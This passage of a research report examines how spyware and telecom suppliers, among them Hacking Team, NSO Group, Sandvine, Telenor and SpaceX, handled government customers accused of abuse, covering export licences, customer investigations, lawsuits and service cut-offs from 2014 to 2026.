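Because of the suspension, Hacking Team could tell the panel in January 2015, in a technically true answer, that it was not currently selling to Sudan. When the panel repeatedly asked whether it had ever sold there, the company replied that past sales were confidential and that the panel had no authority to ask because the software was not a weapon. A lawyer advising the company argued internally that it should be treated like a "sandwich vendor", since nobody would need permission to sell Sudan sandwiches. Russo told colleagues that they "absolutely need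 to avoid being mentioned" in the panel's documents.

The panel answered in March that the software was well suited to military electronic intelligence and might therefore fall under the arms embargo. The law was unclear, and Privacy International's *Eight things we know so far from the Hacking Team hack* noted that the EU's list of military goods, the usual guide to what the embargo covered, did not include this technology. But the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on the Sudan* (Srivastav, Gunaratne and colleagues, 2016) determined that the software could be classified as military equipment. It also found that Hacking Team had "certainly obstructed" the panel's work. The panel reserved the word "certainly" for findings it considered more than 99 per cent likely.

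### Italy's export licence

The Italian government had much more leverage over Hacking Team than the UN panel did. In autumn 2014 the economic development ministry froze all of the company's exports, citing possible uses for "internal repression and violations of human rights". It used a "catch-all" power, which lets a government require an export licence for products that are not on any control list. The campaign group Privacy International had asked for this that March.

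Vincenzetti warned Russo that the freeze could destroy the company, which had about two million in funds and was spending 500,000 a month. Hacking Team sought help from the prime minister's office and from its Italian customers, including the Carabinieri, Italy's military police. Senior military officials intervened with the ministry, and the government lifted the freeze in November. The state both regulated the company and bought from it, a conflict that came up again when Paragon, another spyware maker, broke with Italy in 2025.

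Hacking Team cut off Sudan in the same month, after leaving the panel's letter unanswered since June. Given Russo's explanation, pressure from the Italian government was probably the deciding factor.

The ministry had first proposed to approve each export separately. After the lobbying, it began negotiating a single "global licence" for sales to countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose new spyware controls took effect in the EU in January 2015. Ethiopia was not a member, so a renewed contract with INSA would probably have needed separate approval. Russo expected this in March, which is partly why he thought export rules were a plausible reason for dropping the client.

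In 2016 Italy revoked Hacking Team's global export licence, as Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* reported. The company then had to seek approval for individual exports, much as the ministry had proposed before the lobbying.

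## NSO Group's investigations of its government customers, 2016–2026

NSO Group, an Israeli company founded in 2010, makes Pegasus, a smartphone spyware system, and sells it to police forces, intelligence agencies and armies. NSO has had a written procedure for investigating its customers since April 2020, whereas Hacking Team's managers improvised after each scandal. NSO has also published figures on how many customers it has cut off. Outsiders cannot check most of those figures because NSO does not name the customers, but court cases in London and California have revealed details about a few of them.

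### How NSO handles a complaint

Anyone, including employees, customers and people who think they were targeted, can send a complaint to a confidential email address that the vice president for compliance monitors, according to NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2021). The compliance team also follows press and NGO reports. In 2020 NSO dealt with twelve reports of misuse, eleven of which came from outside the company.

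The team first carries out a preliminary review to see whether it has enough information to investigate and whether the alleged attack was technically possible. According to NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2023), it looks for the agency that might be responsible, the reasons for suspecting Pegasus, and the dates and places of installation. It then checks whether that agency was a customer with access to the product at the time. Seven of the twelve reports in 2020 ended at this stage, because NSO could not find enough information or because the report clearly had nothing to do with its product. Victims have difficulty providing this information because Pegasus works in secret, and a person who discovers it can rarely tell which agency sent it.

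If the complaint passes, NSO's management committee decides whether to open a full investigation and appoints a team led by a lawyer. The team asks the customer about its legal basis for the surveillance and who approved it. The best evidence is the audit log on the customer's system, which records what each operator did and which phones they targeted. NSO says customers cannot alter or delete the log. NSO needs the customer's permission to read it, but the contract requires customers to cooperate. In 2021 NSO wrote that a refusal "shall lead to immediate suspension", but in 2023 it wrote only that a refusal "can result in" suspension, which does not commit NSO to suspending the customer.

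NSO can confirm from a log that an agency targeted a particular phone, but to decide whether the owner was a terrorist, it has to judge the agency's reasons. In one case in 2020, it met the agency's top officials, had a local law firm review the country's laws, and concluded that the customer had kept to its terms. NSO's contracts are stricter than Hacking Team's on this point because they define terrorism and serious crime, and those definitions prevail over conflicting local law. Ethiopia's defence would therefore not have been enough under an NSO contract.

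The investigators report to the management committee and a board committee, which jointly decide what to do. In 2023 the management committee consisted of the chief executive, the general counsel and the head of the client business. The chief executive and general counsel also sat on the five-member board committee, as did NSO's co-founder Omri Lavie. The board committee's only independent director, Yuval Karniel, had been an outside adviser to NSO in 2021. Most of the people deciding what to do about a customer therefore had a direct interest in the company's sales.

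NSO's options after an investigation range from retraining the customer's staff to ending the contract. If the investigation is inconclusive, NSO keeps the customer and adds safeguards. To cut a customer off, it can use what it calls a "kill switch", which remotely shuts down the customer's whole system and disconnects it from every infected phone. Only NSO can restart the system. This is a more complete suspension than the one Hacking Team described for Ethiopia.

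It is less clear how much evidence NSO requires before ending a contract. The 2021 report set the threshold at a "substantiated case of severe misuse", a material breach or a refusal to cooperate. In 2023 NSO said it had dropped six customers after finding the "possibility of systematic product misuse". That is a much lower standard than a substantiated case, though the difference may just be loose drafting.

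### The published figures

NSO has disclosed less about its investigations over time. Its report on 2024 covered three investigations, according to a January 2026 TechCrunch article. NSO dropped the customer after one, and another led to extra monitoring and training, the article said. The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking* pointed out that the report NSO published on 7 January 2026 doesn't give the number of customers dropped over abuse, or even the total number of customers.

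| NSO report | Period | Complaints | Investigations | Customers cut off | Revenue given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2016 to mid-2021 | — | — | 5 disconnected after misuse investigations; 5 others dropped over human rights concerns | Over $100 million |
| 2021 | 2020 only | 12 | 5 | 1 terminated; 2 cases still open | — |
| 2023 | 2021 to 2023 | 39 | 19 | 6 suspended or terminated | $57 million |
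| 2024 | 2024 | — | 3 | 1 terminated | — |
| January 2026 | — | — | — | — | — |

The 2023 report does not separate suspensions from terminations. In one place NSO wrote that it had ended its engagement with six customers since January 2021, and in another it wrote that it had "suspended or terminated" six in the previous two years.

If the $100 million covers all ten customers in the first row, losing a customer appears to cost NSO about $10 million in revenue on average. NSO had only 56 customers in 2023, so a loss that large gives the management committee a strong reason to prefer retraining.

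NSO also claimed in 2023 that reports of misuse had fallen significantly, and credited its compliance programme. But it received 39 reports from 2021 to 2023, an average of 13 a year, which is slightly more than the 12 it received in 2020. The annual number could still have fallen in 2022 and 2023 if an unusually large share of the reports arrived in 2021, when the press published a major investigation of Pegasus.

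NSO also reported in 2021 that allegations of misuse over the previous three years amounted to less than 0.5 per cent of the instances in which customers used Pegasus. This is a poor measure of how common misuse is, because most people whose phones Pegasus infects never find out and so cannot complain.

WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta, sued NSO in California, and court documents unsealed in November 2024 show that NSO had disconnected ten government customers over abuse, according to TechCrunch. The reports seem to give a total of eleven for misuse, five up to mid-2021 and six from 2021 to 2023. Both periods include the first half of 2021, so NSO may have counted one customer twice. It may also have left a suspended customer out of the ten after reconnecting it. Or the ten could be the two groups of five from the 2021 report, in which case the number was out of date and half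 of those customers had left over broader human rights concerns. These explanations cannot be checked without the customers' names. The mismatch is too small to show that NSO misled anyone.

### Saudi Arabia and Israel's export licences

Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul on 2 October 2018. The day before, Citizen Lab had reported that Pegasus had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada who was in contact with Khashoggi. NSO has always denied that its technology played any part in the killing.

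NSO nevertheless cut off Saudi Arabia soon afterwards, according to *The Battle for the World's Most Powerful Cyberweapon*, a *New York Times Magazine* investigation (Bergman and Mazzetti, 2022). It reconnected the kingdom in 2019, with the Israeli government's encouragement, after the private equity firm Novalpina had bought a stake in the company. The WhatsApp case offers some support for the reported reconnection. NSO's lawyer named Saudi Arabia, Mexico and Uzbekistan among the customers accused of hacking WhatsApp users in 2019, according to *NSO Group lawyer names spyware customers in 2019 WhatsApp hack lawsuit* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025). WhatsApp dates those attacks to that spring, so if the accusation is right, the Saudis were without Pegasus for about seven months at most.

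Saudi Arabia lost the service again in 2020, this time because of the Israeli government. Bergman and Mazzetti reported that its export licence had expired and that Israel's defence ministry, citing Saudi abuses, would not renew it. NSO could no longer do routine maintenance, and the system began to fail. The Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, then called Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, whose government wanted Saudi airspace kept open to Israeli flights. The ministry told NSO to switch the system back on that night. An NSO compliance officer refused to do so without a signed licence, but accepted an email from the ministry. A courier delivered the licence the next morning. Netanyahu's spokesman denied that he had traded spyware for political favours.

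This account rests largely on anonymous sources, but Israel does have the power it describes. Israel treats Pegasus as a defence product, so NSO needs one licence from the defence ministry's export control agency to discuss a sale and another to complete it. The buyer must also sign a declaration to the ministry about how it will use the product. NSO configures each customer's system to match the limits in its export licence. In 2021, NSO acknowledged that the agency had refused it licences in "quite a few cases".

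The ministry can therefore stop NSO from serving a customer, whatever NSO thinks of that customer's conduct. In March 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Israel had blocked a sale to Ukraine because it feared angering Russia, a reason unrelated to misuse. The government's influence over which customers NSO keeps is less formal. A licence permits a sale without requiring one, and NSO says it has dropped customers whose licences were still valid. But NSO needs the ministry's approval for all its other contracts, so it would find it hard to refuse if the government wanted a customer reconnected.

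NSO presents the licences as an additional human rights check. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now told The Record that Israel had approved sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan, Serbia and Rwanda. The ministry does appear to have temporarily refused Saudi Arabia over abuses, so human rights may have some influence on its decisions, but the refusal ended after a phone call.

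### Dubai and Princess Haya

The best-documented case of NSO cutting off a customer involves Dubai, part of the United Arab Emirates. Its ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, was in a dispute in the English High Court with his former wife, Princess Haya of Jordan, over their two children. In a judgment published in October 2021, Sir Andrew McFarlane found on the balance of probabilities that agents of the sheikh, Dubai or the UAE had used Pegasus against six phones belonging to the princess, two of her solicitors, her personal assistant and two of her security staff. He also found that the sheikh had given his "express or implied authority". The sheikh rejected the findings, saying they rested on evidence he had not seen.

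The princess's side learned of the hacking from two sources on 5 August 2020. William Marczak, a researcher at Citizen Lab, had found traces of it and passed on a warning through another lawyer. The same day, a senior manager at NSO telephoned Cherie Blair, a British barrister who advised the company on human rights. Blair then told Fiona Shackleton, one of the princess's solicitors, that someone might have misused NSO's software to monitor Shackleton's phone and the princess's. Blair said in evidence that she had asked the manager which state was responsible and was told it was the "little state", which she took to mean Dubai.

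How NSO found out is not clear. Blair said only that possible misuse had come to the company's attention. NSO has repeatedly said that it does not know whom its customers target, yet it had at least two names before its investigation ended. It may have received a tip from outside, perhaps prompted by Marczak's research, or somebody at NSO may have been able to see more than the company admits.

Haya's lawyers told the court that NSO had since ended its contract with the UAE. This is probably the termination that NSO described in its 2021 report without naming the customer. NSO wrote that it had confirmed misuse against a "protected" person in 2020, after talks with the customer and an extensive review of data. The *Guardian* reported in October 2021 that NSO had also stopped Pegasus from working against British phone numbers. NSO's 2023 report describes a similar check, in which the system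 compares each target with a blocklist and uninstalls itself if it finds a match.

NSO acted quickly here and gave up a valuable contract. But the victims were unusually able to cause it trouble, because they included a princess and a member of the House of Lords, Shackleton, and were already involved in a court case. NSO also warned them, although its stated policy is that confidentiality prevents it from telling victims anything or even admitting that a government is its customer. There is no public record of it warning a journalist this way.

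### The suspensions of July 2021

On 18 July 2021 a group of 17 news organisations began publishing the Pegasus Project, based on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers that the journalists believed NSO's customers had selected as possible targets. Amnesty International examined some of the phones and found traces of Pegasus on many. NSO denied that the list was connected to its customers' targets. Less than three weeks earlier, it had written that its investigations left it "convinced" that customers used its products appropriately in the vast majority of cases.

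On 29 July NPR reported that NSO had temporarily blocked several government customers while it investigated possible misuse. NPR's source, an NSO employee, would not say which governments or how many. Suspending first and investigating afterwards is roughly what the US State Department had recommended the year before. The blocks suggest that NSO took some of the allegations more seriously in private than in public. NSO has never said which of these customers it reconnected, and it is unclear whether any of them are among the six in its 2023 report.

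### The critics' case and NSO's reply

Amnesty International's *NSO Group's new transparency report is "another missed opportunity"* said the 2021 report "reads more like a sales brochure". The main complaint is that NSO names no customers, so a researcher who finds Pegasus on a journalist's phone cannot learn whether NSO investigated the government responsible, cut off its access or later restored it. Krapiva told The Record that NSO had presented no evidence of enforcement, not even a list of countries it had withdrawn from.

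No one outside NSO checks its investigations. Before the first report came out, Amnesty International (2021) asked whether an independent party with access to all the necessary information would carry out the audits NSO promised. By 2023 NSO was offering on-site audits of its riskier customers, by its own staff or an independent auditor. Those audits examine the customers, so they do not show whether NSO's conclusions about them were right.

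The third objection is to the logs. An investigation depends on records that sit with the accused agency, and on its explanation of them. Even if nobody can alter the log, the agency can still invent a reason for having targeted someone. (Paragon, a competitor, offered Italy a check of its logs in 2025.)

NSO replies that intelligence agencies insist on secrecy, and that naming them could help the criminals they are watching. It points to its outside advisers, the customers it has dropped and the business it has refused, which it put at over $300 million by 2021. It also argues that a private company can make only limited demands of a sovereign state, so it has called for international rules.

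Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the details of an operation, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of customers dropped, which NSO published in 2021 and 2023 without apparent harm. NSO could also let an independent auditor inspect its files in confidence. Evidence of misuse has continued to emerge. In February 2025 Amnesty found that someone had used Pegasus to target two journalists in Serbia, the third time in two years it had documented such attacks on civil society there.

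The WhatsApp case has also weakened NSO's claim, made in NSO Group's *Human Rights Policy* (2019), that it never uses its products or takes part in their use. *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that documents from the lawsuit suggest NSO, more than its customers, operated Pegasus. WhatsApp's lawyers argued that a customer only had to enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest. This does not prove that NSO knew whom its customers were watching, because an automated system can install spyware without any employee seeing the target's name. But it does suggest that NSO could have built the system to show it more of what its customers were doing, if it had wanted to.

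### The lawsuit, the blacklisting and the new owners

WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019, accusing it of trying to infect about 1,400 devices through WhatsApp's service. WhatsApp had found more than 100 human rights defenders and journalists among the targets, according to AFP's *WhatsApp sues Israeli firm NSO over cyberespionage* (2019). In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton held NSO liable for hacking and breach of contract, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages. Hamilton found this excessive and cut it to about $4 million in October 2025, but she barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, as Kovacs (2025) reported in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*. The injunction could well cost NSO more than the damages, because WhatsApp is an obvious route into many phones.

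In June 2026 WhatsApp said that NSO was still targeting its users, accusing it of sending them links to malicious websites and testing products on WhatsApp accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta files suit against Israel's NSO Group for targeting WhatsApp*. In October Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt, which required "clear and convincing evidence". WhatsApp had relied on the testimony of a single Meta security engineer, and Hamilton ruled that it had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail in its evidence, Smalley (2026) reported in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*. The injunction remains in place.

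People whose phones Pegasus infected have had less success suing NSO than WhatsApp has. On 30 September 2026, a federal court in California dismissed a suit by journalists from El Faro, a Central American news organisation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. The institute represents the journalists and plans to appeal.

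In November 2021, the US Commerce Department put NSO on the Entity List for supplying spyware to governments that used it against journalists and activists. According to SpyLedger's online database entry *Mercenary spyware* (2026), the listing does not freeze NSO's assets or forbid Americans to deal with it, and it was still in force in June 2026. People apparently close to NSO have called the decision "entirely political". Critics answer that researchers had documented hundreds of cases of abuse.

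NSO has spent heavily trying to get off the list, including at least $7.6 million on lobbying between 2020 and 2024, by Panagiotopoulos's count. A group of American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds has since taken over the company. In November 2025 NSO announced that David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel and a friend of President Trump, would become chairman. Chief executive Yaron Shohat stepped down in early 2026, and Lavie has also left. Panagiotopoulos suggests that an American corporate structure might make the listing redundant, since the list applies only to foreign companies.

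Friedman wants to sell to American police forces, and NSO's argument that it can be trusted now depends partly on "finding trustworthy clients". John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab doubts that any client is trustworthy enough. He said in Citizen Lab's *John Scott-Railton on New NSO Group Ownership* (2025) that Pegasus creates an "unbearable temptation for abuse". A spokesperson told TechCrunch in October 2025 that NSO would stay under the Israeli defence ministry's supervision after the change of ownership. The ministry would presumably also have to license any sale to an American police department.

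## Sandvine, Telenor and Starlink: telecom suppliers and state users, 2020–2026

A spyware maker can usually cut off one agency without affecting anyone else. This is harder for companies that equip or run communication networks, because the network a government abuses also carries everybody else's calls and messages.

### Sandvine in Belarus

Sandvine, a Canadian company then owned by the American private equity firm Francisco Partners, makes equipment for deep packet inspection (DPI). Data crosses the internet in small packets, each with a header, which gives the sender's and recipient's addresses, and a payload, which holds part of the message. An ordinary router reads only the header, but DPI equipment also reads the payload and compares it with known patterns to identify the website or app it belongs to. Encryption hides most of the payload, but the first packets of an encrypted connection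 usually contain the site's name in readable form.

The equipment then applies the operator's rule for that kind of traffic. A phone company might give video calls priority over downloads, or block sites known to spread viruses. A censor can use the same kind of rule to discard every packet bound for a news site, or to slow a messaging app until people stop using it. When a web page is unencrypted, the equipment can also respond in place of the website and redirect the user's browser to another address, which may install spyware.

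Nationwide protests followed Belarus's disputed presidential election in August 2020. On 28 August Bloomberg reported that a state-run internet agency had used Sandvine's equipment to block thousands of websites, according to a later article by its reporter Gallagher. The agency, the National Traffic Exchange Center (NTEC), had received the equipment through the Russian company Jet Infosystems, according to the Belarusian broadcaster Belsat. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre noted that US senators and human rights organisations criticised Sandvine, and that the company opened an investigation.

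Sandvine cancelled the deal on 15 September. It said preliminary results showed that someone had inserted "custom code" into its products "to thwart the free flow of information during the Belarus election", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Networking firm Sandvine cancels Belarus contract, citing 'custom code' that aided censorship*. Sandvine called this a human rights violation that had triggered the "automatic termination" of its end-user licence. The licence prohibited using the products to violate human rights, according to Euroradio's *Sandvine cancels deal with Belarus over human rights violations*. Ten days later, Sandvine (2020) also called the alteration a breach of contract.

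The termination came 18 days after the press report, and Sandvine based it on preliminary findings. Hacking Team had required much stronger evidence in the case of Ethiopia. The finding about added code was also convenient for Sandvine. Blocking websites is an ordinary use of DPI, so without the code the company would have had to explain why it had let a Belarusian state agency have the equipment. Nobody outside Sandvine seems to have examined the code.

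Sandvine also promised to make no more sales in Belarus, and it stopped providing software updates and technical help. But the equipment stayed in Belarus and still worked, so the censors could keep using it without updates, as censors in Yemen had done with Websense's filter. Sandvine asked NTEC to return the equipment and was still demanding it on 25 September. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now called the decision "a positive step" but said the harm was "already done".

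### Sandvine in Egypt and the US blacklist

Sandvine left Egypt only after the US government intervened. Its devices had been used there to block human rights websites and inject spyware into the phone of opposition politician Ahmed al-Tantawi, according to Shalaby's *Egypt*. Citizen Lab had linked Sandvine's technology to several hacks of al-Tantawi's phone in 2023.

Sandvine does not seem to have explained publicly why it treated Belarus and Egypt differently. One possible reason is that it could accuse its customer in Belarus of tampering with the product. No one has reported added code in Egypt, where the equipment may have worked as designed. But a licence clause against human rights violations would cover that use too, if Sandvine's Egyptian contract contained one.

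Politics may have mattered more. By late September 2020 the United States no longer recognised Alexander Lukashenko as the elected leader of Belarus, a decision Sandvine publicly applauded. A company owned by an American investment firm risked little by dropping his government as a customer. Leaving Egypt, an American partner, would have been more awkward.

The US Commerce Department put Sandvine on the Entity List in February 2024 for supplying deep packet inspection (DPI) technology to the Egyptian government (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Additions of Entities, Revisions of Entries, and Removal of an Entity*, 2024). Sandvine then announced that it would withdraw from dozens of countries it considered undemocratic, including Egypt. The department removed the company from the list on 21 October, citing changes to its governance and business practices (Bureau of Industry and Security,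 *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms*, 2024).

Sandvine was on the US Entity List for about eight months. It gave up the customers, whereas NSO has lobbied for years to get off the same list. But like Amazon's pause on police use of its face recognition, Sandvine's withdrawal did not depend on evidence against each customer.

### Telenor in Myanmar

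Telenor, a telecom company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, ran one of Myanmar's four mobile networks, with about 18 million customers, when the army seized power on 1 February 2021. The new military government could give Telenor orders under local law, as Egypt's government could with Vodafone. Telenor therefore had no separate service for the junta that it could suspend.

The Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement SOMO on behalf of 474 CSOs vs. Telenor ASA* (2025) is the fullest public account of what followed. The contact point hears complaints under the OECD's voluntary guidelines for multinational companies.

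The junta pressed Telenor to activate equipment for intercepting communications in real time. Telenor had bought, installed, tested and readied it, but says it never switched it on. Activation required software updates, which EU sanctions had prohibited since April 2018 and Norwegian rules since that July. Telenor therefore could not comply without breaking sanctions, but refusing might endanger its staff. The company called activation a "red line", though it also said it would probably have given way if anyone had threatened its employees.

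Telenor did hand over stored records, which can include a customer's registration details, calls and locations. They can show whom an activist called and from where, but not what was said. Before the coup, Telenor refused some official requests for these records, about 14 per cent in 2019 and 6 per cent in 2020. Afterwards it complied with every request.

Telenor received 153 requests in 2021, each of which could cover several people. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported in 2025 that Telenor had given the junta data on 1,300 customers after the coup. When the contact point invited Telenor to comment, the company did not dispute the figure. The contact point could not investigate whether the records led to particular arrests, but thought they could have been "part of a puzzle" that helped the authorities find people.

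Telenor considered three ways to leave: returning its licence to the government, switching off the network at once or selling the business. It chose to sell, arguing that this would keep customers, hospitals and banks connected and preserve an operator independent of the military. On 8 July 2021 it announced that it would sell to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million.

By November, Telenor knew that the junta would probably require M1 to give a local company a majority of the shares. The shares went to Shwe Byain Phyu, which was publicly known to have close connections to the military. The argument about an independent operator no longer held, but Telenor completed the sale on 25 March 2022.

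The new owners received the customer records and the interception equipment. Telenor says it had considered deleting the traffic data. But its data centre was in an area under martial law, deletion would have taken a long time, and the military would probably have noticed before it was finished. The employees involved could have faced execution without trial. Telenor also needed the data to keep the business running.

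A study that Telenor later funded as part of mediation over the sale advised people to assume that interception was active on all four networks by 2024. Any buyer would have been under pressure to comply with the junta, so interception might have happened even if Telenor had not chosen M1. But a majority owner with military connections had less reason to resist or to help customers protect themselves.

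### The complaint against Telenor

In July 2021 the Dutch research organisation SOMO complained to the contact point on behalf of 474 Myanmar civil society groups. They argued that the sale put customers at risk, that Telenor had not consulted them, and that it could at least have told people what records it held and helped them reduce the risk. Telenor replied that it was selling as a last resort. It put off formal mediation until after the sale, citing staff safety, and by then the new owners had the data.

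In mediation in June 2022, Telenor and the complainants agreed that all of Telenor's options had carried severe risks. The mediation broke down in 2024 over a fund for people in danger from digital surveillance. The complainants asked Telenor for $180 million, or $10 per former customer, to pay for emergency grants and safer ways to communicate, among other things. Telenor wanted the fund only to teach people about digital risks. It accused the complainants of adding new demands, while SOMO's *Telenor failed to respect human rights in Myanmar sale* blamed Telenor for refusing to discuss its contribution.

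The contact point ruled largely against Telenor in December 2025. It criticized Telenor for systematically putting its employees' safety first instead of weighing the risks to staff and customers as circumstances changed. It also said Telenor should have reassessed the sale once it learned of the local ownership requirement, and written human rights obligations into its contract with M1. Telenor had no exit plan before the coup, although the authorities were already demanding real-time interception.

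Telenor (2025) disagreed with several of these conclusions. It said it had made its decisions under significant pressure from the regime and international sanctions, using the information available at the time.

The finding about employees is hard to assess because Telenor withheld its security assessments on safety grounds, which left the contact point little basis for saying when an employee could safely have refused a request. The contact point's criticism of Telenor's preparation is more convincing. Before the coup, Telenor could have warned customers about the records it kept and, if Myanmar's rules allowed it, stored less data, without requiring anyone to defy soldiers.

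The UN Guiding Principles ask companies to weigh the harm they might do by leaving. Telenor gave the contact point an impact assessment, updated in November 2021, that covered immediate abandonment and insolvency but not the sale Telenor had already announced. The company says it also assessed the sale, but it has not published that assessment.

The OECD complaint is now closed. The contact point cannot order compensation, but it recommended that Telenor help set up and pay for the relief fund. In April 2026 a Swedish non-profit, the Justice and Accountability Initiative, filed a class action against Telenor on behalf of customers whose data it had shared with the military, according to SOMO's *Telenor's role in severe human rights violations in Myanmar*. Claimants had notified Telenor in October 2025 that they would sue. They alleged that the data sharing had led to detention, torture and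 at least one execution.

Telenor may also face a criminal investigation in Norway. The foreign ministry filed a complaint over possible sanctions breaches, and two human rights groups, ICJ Norway and Justice for Myanmar, jointly filed another. The police security service saw no reasonable basis for an investigation, but by December 2025 the national prosecuting authority had sent the case back for more work.

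### Starlink's limits in Ukraine, 2022–2023

SpaceX objected to Ukraine's use of Starlink, a commercial service, in attacks on Russian forces, not to abuse of civilians. That use might break the company's terms even if the attacks were lawful.

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, arrived in Ukraine soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Users connect through a small terminal, which works even where the fighting has destroyed phone masts, and the Ukrainian army quickly came to depend on it. SpaceX decides where its terminals can connect.

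Accounts differ on how SpaceX used its control over Starlink coverage in Ukraine in 2022. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had told engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to activate it. Isaacson accepted the correction. In July 2025 Reuters reported that, in a separate episode, Musk had ordered a shutdown around Kherson during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

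If Musk's version of the Crimean episode is right, he declined to extend a service rather than suspending one. The attack failed for lack of a connection either way, but refusing to take part in a new operation is different from cutting off soldiers who already rely on the service, which is what Reuters described at Kherson.

In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones. She said offensive use had not been part of any agreement. An adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky responded that SpaceX had to choose a side. That June the Pentagon confirmed that it had contracted with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine. This gave the US government a contract it could enforce, and Ukraine no longer relied only on SpaceX's goodwill and donated or commercial accounts.

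Ukraine now also uses Starshield, SpaceX's version of Starlink for governments and armed forces. *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again* (Ravid, 2026) reports that Ukraine gets access through an agreement with the US government and uses Starshield to fly reconnaissance drones and intercept Russian ones.

### The speed limits of autumn 2026

On 13 October 2026 SpaceX limited some services in Ukraine without warning, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Elon Musk ordered the Starlink restrictions that disabled Ukrainian drones*. After SpaceX fixed some initial outages, terminals worked on the move only at speeds of up to 100 miles (about 160 km) per hour, but the limit did not slow their data.

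In his explanation on 24 October, Musk wrote that Ukraine had violated Starlink's terms by using a civilian service for offensive drone strikes, and that SpaceX had closed this "loophole" the week before. Ukrainian officials disputed that they had broken the terms, according to Scripps News' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026).

Starlink's published terms only partly support Musk. They describe Starlink as "not designed or intended for use with or in offensive or defensive weaponry" (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*). This reads more like a description of the product than a ban. If it is a ban, it also covers defensive weapons, although Musk said defensive use was allowed.

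A breach of Starlink's civilian terms also cannot explain a limit on Starshield, which SpaceX designed for military customers. Musk said that the US government owned and controlled Starshield and set any limits on it.

On 16 October, Banco and Slattery (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, that the order had come from the White House. A senior official told Reuters that the president had made no such request. Four days later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Musk had ordered the limit himself, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Ordered Starlink Movement Limit Affecting Ukraine Drones, WSJ Reports* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the Pentagon had issued no directive, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the US government had "nothing to do" with Starlink's decisions.

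The Pentagon contracts had not settled who was responsible. Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether the department or its contractors had contributed to the disruption. They objected in particular to the lack of notice.

Zelensky said on 24 October that both services were again running at the speeds Ukraine needed, and thanked Trump and members of Congress for their help. But one of his advisers, Serhii Beskrestnov, told the Associated Press that the cap was still in place.

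The disruption got worse in November. A Ukrainian official told Ravid that the restrictions affected 10 per cent of missions on the first day and 50 per cent on the second, and that every mission was failing by the third. Zelensky noted that the new restrictions began shortly before Trump's envoys met Vladimir Putin at the Kremlin. According to *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three* (Katola, 2026), senior Ukrainian officials told the *Financial Times* that they saw the cap as pressure during the peace talks. The timing is consistent with their view but does not prove it.

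SpaceX said that there had been "no change". Zelensky said the company had told Ukraine that any connection problems were technical, which he did not believe. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that two Ukrainian soldiers said in mid-November that the limits were still in place. Zelensky was still complaining of them on 24 November, according to NV's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense* (2026). There is therefore fairly strong evidence that a speed limit exists, but accounts of who ordered it are contradictory.

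### What each supplier could switch off, and who was harmed

Sandvine could withhold only updates, support and future sales. Withholding them did little to help Belarusians, since the equipment could keep blocking websites without them. It may even have done some harm, since Sandvine said it had licensed the technology partly to keep out malware, and a malware filter needs frequent updates more than a list of banned news sites does.

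Telenor could have shut down its whole network, which would have stopped the junta from collecting new records through it but not from seizing the old ones. A shutdown would also have cut off 18 million people, some of whom were using the mobile network to reach encrypted apps such as Signal. Selling the business kept them connected, but much of the risk fell on the customers the junta was looking for, who also had the most reason to want their records deleted.

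SpaceX had much finer control because it can restrict its service remotely, by area or by a terminal's speed, without the customer's help. Ukraine also has no ready substitute. Musk wrote that without Starlink "the Ukrainian front line would collapse immediately". He said this was not a threat, but a supplier in that position has something close to a veto over military operations.

A terminal's speed is also a poor way to tell whether a drone is attacking or defending. Ukraine uses Starshield both to strike Russian depots and command posts and to ram interceptors into Russian jet-powered drones. Some of the Russian drones can fly at up to 600 km per hour, according to Katola, and the cap held some of Ukraine's most-used drones to about half their previous speed. The cap may have been meant to stop offensive strikes, but it also weakened Ukraine's air defences, which protect civilians.

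## Cellebrite's decisions on phone-unlocking tools, 2020–2026

Cellebrite, an Israeli company listed on Nasdaq, sells police forces and intelligence agencies tools for unlocking and copying seized phones. In February 2025 it stopped some Serbian customers from using its tools after Amnesty International found that the authorities had broken into the phones of journalists and activists. A year later Citizen Lab published similar evidence from Jordan and Kenya, but Cellebrite does not appear to have cut off either country.

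### What the tool does and how Cellebrite can disable it

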